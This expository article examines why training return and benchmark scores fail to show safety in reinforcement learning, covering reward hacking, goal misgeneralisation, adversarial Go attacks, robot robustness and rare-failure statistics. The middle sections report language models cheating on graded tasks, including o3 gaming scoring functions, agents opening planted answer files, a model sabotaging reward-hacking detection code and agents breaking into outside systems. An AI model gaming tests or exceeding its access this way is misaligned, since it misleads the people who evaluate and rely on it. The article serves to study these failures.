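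Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even when the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so that policies with a higher proxy reward generally also had a higher true reward. A designer who had checked the proxy on weak agents could have concluded that it was safe. The true reward dropped when a stronger agent found behaviour that the weak ones had never tried.

In four settings the true reward did not fall, so a flawed proxy doesn't always lead to reward hacking. But the result undermines the common assumption that a reward that worked for the last version of an agent will also work for a better one.

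### Learned rewards and the case for a better reward

Researchers have seen the same pattern in rewards learned from human judgement. In 2017, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which earned a high learned reward without a grasp. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues published plots from Atari games in which the learned and true rewards rose together until the true reward collapsed and the learned one kept rising. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found a similar decline when they optimised language models too hard against a learned reward.

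The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens in current systems. Early in training, a high learned reward corresponds to real quality. With further optimisation, the system produces outputs unlike the examples used to learn the reward, and their scores depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, found this problem in models that generate videos of robots performing tasks. One learned reward scored a video 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality when something in the video hid the physical defects. Another scored a video 3 out of 5 for physics when it broke physical laws. Some models avoided mistakes by generating videos in which almost nothing moved.

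Li and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is a design problem to be solved with better rewards, since stronger algorithms may only exploit a bad reward more effectively. Their reward system first describes what happens in a video without knowing the task, then compares the description with a fixed list of requirements. A video that clearly fails the task gets zero reward, however good it looks. They report that this reduced undeserved rewards and that training with the system improved three video models.

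The boat race also has an easy fix, the same as for the parcel robot that paced back and forth: deduct 3 points for each step backwards off an arrow square. There are even guarantees, provided that one relaxes the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that are correlated with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable if

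$$J_r(\pi^{*}_{\tilde r})<J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $J_r$ is the expected true return, $\pi^{*}_{\tilde r}$ is the best policy under the proxy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy. The paper proves, under its assumptions, that the repaired reward is not hackable in this sense. Optimising it fully can't produce a policy worse than the reference.

Better rewards are worth having, but someone has to find the fault in a reward before they can repair it, and the return doesn't show it. The faulty boat-race reward and the repaired one can both produce a return curve that rises smoothly to a maximum. Designers found the fault by watching the boat, and Li and colleagues found theirs by examining high-scoring videos.

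It is also hard to know when the repairs are finished. Li and colleagues went through 16 versions of their system, using 180 videos to find its mistakes, and warn that those videos can't show how well it works on new ones. Leike and colleagues wrote a separate performance function for each gridworld and caution that these functions may not carry over to other examples of the same problem. Training an agent on one of them would fix its behaviour in that gridworld but teach researchers little about other gridworlds. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

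### Language models on automatically graded tasks

Programming seems to offer the better reward that this argument requires. A program can run code and check the result, so no person has to judge whether the code looks right. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on many programming tasks checked this way, and researchers test the finished models on similar tasks.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that models often cheat on its tests. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run. The higher rate may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, although those tasks were also harder.

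Strictly speaking, o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. METR infers that the model learned to cheat during training, where it did receive one, and carried the habit over. People who attempted the same tasks could earn money for a high score, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the same way. (People did have simpler options, such as starting the clock late.)

These results weaken the objection that it is unfair to judge an agent on a score it never saw. The CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race, but o3 can describe what its user wants. After o3 planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it consistently said its actions were acceptable.

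Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. The model planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs even when told its work would help scientists with real research, though METR thinks the model could probably detect that the story was contrived.

METR's figures may be too low, because each of its two methods for finding cheating missed some cases. One method looked for suspiciously high scores, and the other had a second model read the records. On the same runs of an older model, both methods found the same two cases, the model found two more, and the score check found one more. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) still describes the methods for measuring reward hacking as underdeveloped, partly because they so often rely on a model to judge the records afterwards.

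In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. At about the point where the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks, for example by cooperating with malicious users. In one test, it tried in 12% of runs to sabotage research code for detecting reward hacking.

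Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in chats, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it acted as an agent. The researchers deliberately created conditions in which a model would learn to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. It does show that the problems missed by measuring return can go beyond a badly done task, since two models with the same high score on coding tasks may treat their users differently.

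### Cheating in 2026

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that newer models still cheat, though it wasn't looking for cheating at first. It sought programming tasks at the edge of what current models can do by looking for tasks on which the reward varied between attempts. The records of those attempts showed that nearly every model tried to cheat, even though the environment had been hardened against it. Some models recognised that they were in a test and cheated anyway. Rewards alone can't distinguish a task that a model solves half of the time from one on which it cheats successfully half of the time.

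*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) measured cheating by nine AI agents across ten kinds of work. In each environment, the instructions make clear that the user expects honest work, and a planted clue leads to a way of avoiding it. For example, an agent has to use visual evidence to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata point to a file with the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to open the file, but not if it merely notices the clue.

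The table shows the percentages for five of the agents in four of the ten categories. The overall figure is the plain average of all ten categories.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Client work | Board games | Software engineering | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 55 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
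| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 40 | 93 | 5 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 55 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

Like any weighted sum, the overall figures hide differences between the components. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same overall figure, but only one of them is a reasonable choice for a firm that wants an honest chess opponent, and neither is a reasonable choice for a firm that prepares work for clients. An evaluator who tested only software engineering would conclude that four of these five agents cheat on at most 10% of tasks.

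Explicit instructions such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating but didn't end it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had a higher cheating score after a reminder to do its own work. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action. Phan and colleagues report that older models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less on matched tasks, even when they found the opportunity. This fits the pattern Pan and colleagues found in much simpler agents, although the recent Claude Opus 5.5 also had a low cheating score.

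Such percentages depend heavily on the wording of the task. In a chess environment from earlier work, the original instructions asked agents to beat the best current chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues changed the instructions to ask agents to demonstrate their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. They also warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

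Reward hacking has had effects outside the tests. According to Phan and colleagues, Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned, among other things, to satisfy a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Reward gaming also contributed to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### Three estimates for one model

Cheating also makes it difficult to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

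METR fits a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $t=h$, the probability is one half.

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR then has to decide how to treat those attempts, and an invented example shows how much that decision matters. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves five without cheating, passes three by cheating and fails two. For simplicity, let $\beta$ be 0.5.

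| Cheating attempts count as | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Failures | 5 of 10 | 16 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 5 of 7 | 100 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | 8 of 10 | 256 hours | Over 270 hours | None given |

In the example, how three disputed attempts are scored changes the horizon by a factor of 16. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest change in the success rate greatly shifts the length at which half the attempts succeed. The invented numbers can't explain METR's results in detail, but they show how the same runs can produce such different estimates.

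METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. The resulting 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the same attempts as successes would put it far ahead of both, so the models' ranking depends on how the testers treat cheating.

None of the three methods is clearly right. If a model cheats on a task it could have solved honestly, counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Cheating that METR failed to detect could distort all three figures.

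METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

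## Why return in the training environment does not show robustness

A policy can fail badly even if its reward is exactly right. Suppose the parcel robot trains in a building where the stairwell door is always closed. Policies A and B both cut through any open door that shortens the route, but at the top of a staircase A turns back and B drives on. In training, both take the 40-step detour, touch nobody and earn 60 points. Then somebody props the stairwell door open, and a robot following policy B falls down the stairs.

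The expected return could not have revealed the difference, because it weights each reward by how often the policy is expected to collect it. What the policy would do in a state that the robot never reaches therefore has no effect on the return. If two policies choose the same actions in every state that one of them reaches, they reach the same states equally often and have the same return, however much they differ elsewhere.

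The visit counts also depend on the building. An open door changes the transition probabilities, which gives the top of the stairs a positive count. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in testing or use. The tie between A and B is an example of underspecification, in which the training conditions and the reward do not determine which of several policies the agent will learn.

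Running another million episodes in the same building would only give an evaluator a more precise estimate of the 60 points. The robot may have seen more of the building while exploring, but the finished policy's return doesn't measure how it behaves in those places either. Failures that happen in training, but too rarely to appear in a test, are a separate problem.

None of this proves the robot will learn policy B. Neural networks often behave sensibly in unfamiliar situations, and a robot that avoids ledges elsewhere may well avoid stairs. But that depends on how the network generalises, and the only way to find out is to test the robot under different conditions.

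### Changed layouts, physics and sensors

One of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues is a small test of this kind, in which the agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. It trains on a single map, and in the test the bridge is one square higher or lower. An agent that reached the goal in ten steps would score 40. After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 on the test maps and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, scoring −100.

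An agent trained on only one map has no reason to look at the lava, because a memorised sequence of moves earns as much reward in training as a policy that checks where the bridge is. This is a fair objection to the test, and another case of underspecification. Leike and colleagues withheld other maps on purpose, because an agent trained on many versions would hardly need to generalise. They describe two kinds of policy that could pass. One senses the lava and steers around it, and the other keeps as far from the lava as it can on the training map, which helps even if the agent can't observe the change.

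Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained agents on their four simulated tasks under normal conditions, then changed one physical property at a time, such as the length of the pole on the cart, the friction of the ground or the size of the humanoid's head. In many cases the trained policy then failed completely.

The researchers also simulated sensors that stick at one value or drop out for a while. The agents had these faulty sensors throughout training, so they had a chance to adapt, but their final performance still fell significantly. Performance also fell significantly as the researchers delayed the agents' actions or observations by up to 20 steps. Delaying rewards did much less damage, with a significant drop only when the delay approached 100 steps.

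### Unseen levels

A shift can occur without introducing a new kind of difficulty. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs right past obstacles to collect a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others of the same kind. At the time, the most common benchmarks used the same environments for training and testing.

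Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on a practically unlimited supply. They repeated this five times and measured each score over 10,000 episodes. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent with the practically unlimited supply did best on new levels.

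Testing on separate levels also changed which training methods looked useful. Several standard techniques against overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, improved scores on new levels. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped even more. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning researchers had rarely used the standard techniques because they bring no visible benefit when agents are tested on the levels they trained on.

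But a small gap doesn't prove robustness. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) repeated the test on more games, with 500 training levels for each. It found a lot of overfitting in most of them. In some of the others, the gap was small only because the agent played badly on all levels. Evaluators therefore need both scores, not just the difference.

### A wrong goal, competently pursued

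In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels, giving them 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

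Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward. Here the reward was correct, so this is a robustness problem rather than reward hacking. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same return on every training level, and the agents learned the one that was probably easier.

It can sound odd to attribute a goal to a neural network. Langosco and colleagues give a formal criterion, which applies when the test reward is low and, on average over the agent's trajectories $\tau$,

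$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the trajectory if some unknown reward guides the behaviour, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability if the policy is an arbitrary rule with no goal. The researchers computed these probabilities only for a gridworld. They also accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, although further tests gave more support to "go right" as its goal.

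They found similar behaviour in other games:

- A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem (89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line was in the way). Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour, and nothing in training had told the agent.
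- An agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless.

Even in a test with changed conditions, a success rate reported without a baseline can hide the problem by looking like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 points more than a baseline agent (55.50%). The paper suggests that even this difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

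More varied training can solve the problem, and sometimes very little variation is enough, but the training return does not show how much is needed. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The mouse needed more variation, and kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large part of the maze.

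### Opponents that look for weaknesses

Even when the return is the probability of winning a game, it depends on the opponent, which is part of the environment. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, became much stronger than any human by playing against itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its moves but couldn't see the network's weights. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against a version that searched far enough ahead to be superhuman. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of the time.

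The adversary won by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until too late. The adversary plays Go poorly enough that amateurs can beat it, even though KataGo can beat any amateur who plays normally. Human experts also learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

Go is too complex for perfect play, so every program must lose to something, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The result is striking because the weakness took relatively little compute to find and a beginner can learn to avoid it. The weakness hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to review their own games, but it would be serious for anyone betting on the program against strangers.

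KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- Practice from hand-picked positions: the defended program never lost to the original adversary. After further training, which took 8% of the computing power used for the defence, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation of its old strategy. Another adversary won 91% with a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
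- Repeated attack and defence: over nine rounds, the program learned to beat each new adversary almost every time. The last adversary still won 90% of games, and a separately trained one won 81% with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power.
- A different type of neural network: the ring attack beat this too, so the old type of network wasn't the cause.

The defences gave some protection. When the program from the nine rounds searched much further ahead, the last adversary's win rate fell to 42%. But each defence worked mainly against attacks that had appeared in training. The variations look similar to people, who can handle all of them equally well, whereas the program's defence against one variation did not carry over to others.

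### Robots with near-perfect scores

Current robot software shows the same pattern. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that controls a robot based on camera images and a written instruction. Many learn mostly from demonstrations, and some also use reinforcement learning. Researchers usually report the share of tasks completed, which is the expected return when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

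The most common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which many models succeed more than 90% of the time. *See What Matters* (2026) describes the scores as highly saturated. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test reuses the training instructions, objects, goals and scenery, with barely visible differences in where the objects start.

When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. A newer model, π0.5, also failed, but only at about twice the displacement. On one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. The models had nearly equal scores on the standard test but differed a lot in robustness.

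The recordings suggest that the models had largely memorised movements. After the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, a model still reached for its usual place. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction was "xxx". One model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but it consistently failed when told to do both.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for four of them, including RIPT-VLA, which uses reinforcement learning. The last column shows results for a newer method from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), which describes the robot's movements relative to what it currently sees instead of in fixed coordinates.

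| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA | RIPT-VLA | Newer method (2026) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard test | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 97.5 | – |
| Camera moved | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 | 58.3 | 69.7 |
| Robot starts in a different pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 | 36.7 | 66.0 |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| Lighting changed | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 | 87.9 | 98.3 |
| Background changed | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 90.4 | 93.3 |
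| Noisy images | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 | 73.8 | 84.0 |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 | 76.5 | 82.1 |

UniVLA scores within two and a half points of RIPT-VLA on the standard test, but when the camera is moved, UniVLA succeeds about one time in 23 and RIPT-VLA more than half the time. An average over the seven changes would obscure this difference, which matters to a buyer who expects people to knock the camera. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) similarly argues for reporting each kind of change separately, since each isolates a different source of failure.

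Even a good robustness score can be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT loses only 15.6 points when the instruction is reworded, but this doesn't show that it understands language well. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, the model did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they told it to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because it usually still fetched the soup. In training, the scene alone had been enough to determine the task, so a policy that ignored the instruction could score as well as one that followed it.

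Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The unweighted average over the seven changes is 73% for OpenVLA-OFT and 82% for the newer method. *RoboSeed* (October 2026) tested ABot-M0, which succeeded in 96.75% of attempts on the standard test and 80.03% on the changed tasks, without extra training. It failed about six times as often on the changed tasks. *RoboSeed* cautions that the kinds of change differ in difficulty, so the scores don't establish what causes the failures.

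### Whether robustness pays for itself

Leike and colleagues suggest that safety researchers should prioritize the problem of faulty rewards over robustness, because a more robust agent usually earns more reward. On this view, ordinary training should gradually fix robustness problems without a separate measure for them.

A small example shows when this works. Suppose a fast policy earns 65 points on a dry floor and −40 on a wet one, because the robot slides into people. A careful policy earns 55 on a dry floor and 50 on a wet one. If a share $q$ of the training runs take place on wet floors, the careful policy's advantage in expected return is

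$$J(\text{careful})-J(\text{fast})=-10(1-q)+90q=100q-10$$

The cautious policy has a higher average return than the fragile one only if more than 10% of the runs are on wet floors. With no wet floors, training favours the fragile policy, because caution lowers the return by 10 points a run and has no benefit. Training still favours the fragile policy when 5% of the runs are on wet floors, even though the robot encounters them regularly.

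The experiments fit this account. A few randomly placed coins changed what the CoinRun agents learned, and KataGo learned to beat an attack once its practice games included positions from that attack. But the reply fails for lava bridges that moved after training and for attacks nobody had tried yet.

An agent can also fail to handle a condition it has encountered in training. In another gridworld by Leike and colleagues, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points on its way to a reward of 50. The whisky makes it act at random 90% of the time, so it takes far longer to reach the goal. Rainbow drank the whisky even though this lowered its return. Its learning rule estimates the value of drinking as if the agent could then act optimally, which it can't. With a rule that learns from what the agent actually does, Rainbow avoided the whisky.

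Agents can also gain some robustness to conditions that training never included, if designers change the objective. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, studied policies that maximise

$$\bar G(\pi)+\alpha\,\bar S(\pi)$$

where $\bar G$ is the expected return, $\bar S$ is the expected total entropy of the policy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices over the available actions), and $\alpha$ sets how much the entropy counts. With strong penalties for failure, such an agent avoids places where only a few actions are safe. In a grid with a cliff, raising $\alpha$ moved the preferred path away from the edge, and the agent then coped better with random errors in its movements that were larger than any in training.

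The safer path is longer, so the agent gives up some reward to keep a safety margin. Training on return alone would give it no reason to take that path. The evidence covers only errors in the agent's own movements, and Massiani and colleagues leave a fuller theoretical explanation to later work.

They also point out that other researchers often use "robust" to mean that the return stays high under changed conditions. Their own standard is that the policy still respects its safety constraints. The parcel robot shows why these standards can differ. If a wet floor makes it bump into one person in every ten runs, with a 20-point penalty for each collision, its average return falls only from 60 to 58.

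### Training for a range of conditions

Since training can only reward robustness to conditions it includes, designers can include more of them. In domain randomisation, the agent trains on many versions of the environment and maximises its average return over them:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{p\sim D}\big[J_p(\pi)\big]$$

Here $p$ is one version, such as a particular floor, $J_p(\pi)$ is the expected return on it, and $D$ is the distribution the designers draw versions from.

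A robust Markov decision process replaces the average with the worst case. The designers choose an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition probabilities, and the agent looks for

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_p(\pi)$$

The two objectives can select different policies. In the wet-floor example, with 5% wet floors:

| Policy | Dry floor | Wet floor | Average | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
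| Fast | 65 | −40 | 59.75 | −40 |
| Careful | 55 | 50 | 54.75 | 50 |
| Stay in the depot | −300 | −300 | −300 | −300 |

Domain randomisation selects the fast policy, and the worst-case objective the careful one. The designers could also get the careful policy while still maximising average return, by raising the share of wet floors in training to 20%. The careful policy would then average 54 points and the fast one 44. The designers would be training for a building wetter than the real one, which may be sensible but is a decision about how much accidents matter.

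Judging policies by their worst case has the opposite weakness. Suppose the designers add an icy floor to the set, on which the fast policy earns −500 and the careful one −400. Staying in the depot now has the best worst case, at −300, so the robot never delivers anything, even in summer. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that robust solutions tend to be overly conservative. In the version they describe, the adverse conditions can change at every step, as if the floor froze whenever that would do the most harm. They mention "soft-robust" methods as a compromise.

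Wider ranges also make learning harder. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues varied the length of the cart's pole between episodes, learning slowed as they widened the range from 0.9 to 1.1 times the normal length up to 0.3 to 3 times. The same happened in the other tasks.

High return across a wider range of training conditions still doesn't show how a policy will behave outside that range. Two policies that act the same under every condition in the range have the same average return and the same worst-case return, even if they would act differently outside it. For example, training an agent with every pole length from 0.3 to 3 teaches it nothing about how to handle a stuck sensor.

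Tests also cover a limited range of conditions. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A GPU-Parallel Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single policy on 40 LIBERO tasks and reported a mean success rate of 90.1%. They drew new object positions for each test episode, which makes the test harder to pass by memorising movements than it is with LIBERO's fixed starts. But they drew those positions from the area the demonstrations had covered, and they tested the policy on the tasks it had trained on. The score is good evidence that the policy can handle new arrangements inside that area, but little evidence that it can handle objects placed outside it.

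Evaluators can reserve some conditions for testing, as the researchers did with the lava bridge and the moved camera, but they have to think of those conditions first. Leike and colleagues warn that a test suite can reveal problems but can't prove that none exist. They want to combine testing with interpretability, which examines how a network reaches its decisions, and formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system behaves as required. In 2017, they wrote that researchers had yet to develop either for deep reinforcement learning.

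## Rare failures that an average hides

Suppose the parcel robot's reward is correct, and its designers test the robot in the building where it will work. About once in 10,000 deliveries, it drives into a glass door and loses 100 points. This lowers its expected return by 100/10,000 = 0.01 points. If an otherwise identical robot that never hits the door has an expected return of 60, this one has 59.99.

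### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident in each episode, and an accident lowers that episode's return by 100. Accidents then lower the expected return by 0.01. A test of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no accidents, since $0.9999^{1000}\approx0.90$. Most of the remaining tests contain one accident, which lowers the average return by 0.1, ten times the true amount.

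Longer tests help slowly, because ordinary deliveries also vary. If the returns have a standard deviation of 10, the 95% margin of error for the average of $n$ episodes is $1.96\times10/\sqrt{n}$. To shrink it to 0.01, the designers need

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times10}{0.01}\right)^2\approx 3.8\text{ million episodes.}$$

Counting broken doors takes far fewer episodes than detecting them from the average return, because slow lifts and long routes affect the return but not the count. About 30,000 episodes give a 95% chance of seeing at least one broken door.

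A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the robot fails with probability $p$, it gets through $n$ episodes without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with the test at 95% confidence, which is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 episodes with no failures, the designers can claim only that the robot fails less than once in 333 deliveries, a limit 30 times the true rate. To claim less than one failure in 10,000, they need 30,000 episodes with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

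Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The rule assumes that testers notice every failure and that the episodes are independent and resemble real use.

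### Deaths on real roads

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety relative to such figures. The table shows the miles required for 95% confidence.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
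|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A rate no higher than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the rule of three. For the second, testers have to observe about $(1.96/0.2)^2\approx96$ failures, which would take the parcel robot 960,000 deliveries. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test drives alone can't demonstrate how safe the cars are, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they go on sale.

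Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has nearly reached the first of these distances, with 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). If nobody had died, the rule of three would put the death rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. A single death raises that limit to about 1.75. The news report *Data* (2026) mentions a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, fell, and was struck by another car. The limit therefore depends on whether evaluators count a crash that the Waymo may have done nothing to cause. Clubic says Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

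More frequent events are easier to compare. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an insurers' research institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. At those rates, Waymo would have about 64 crashes over that distance and human drivers about 203, a difference too large to be due to chance.

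Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and claims 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer in total, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the death rate, and it depends on Waymo's estimate of what human drivers would have done. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, also warns that combined safety figures can make unusual cases seem less important, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

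### Searching for failures

Testers can look for failures where they are most likely instead of waiting for one to happen. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this with a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the shape of the track or the humanoid's starting pose.

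Such a predictor needs many examples of failure, but the fully trained humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often. To find a failure, their program drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

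| Goal | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Find one failure of the car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure of the humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the car's failure rate to within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are for 95% confidence. Random testing would need more episodes than the humanoid's entire training to have a 95% chance of seeing it fall once. A simpler search, which replayed starting poses that had led to falls in training, took a median of 10,000 episodes. It found no falls for one of the five humanoids, because that agent had learned to handle all of those poses but could still fall from others.

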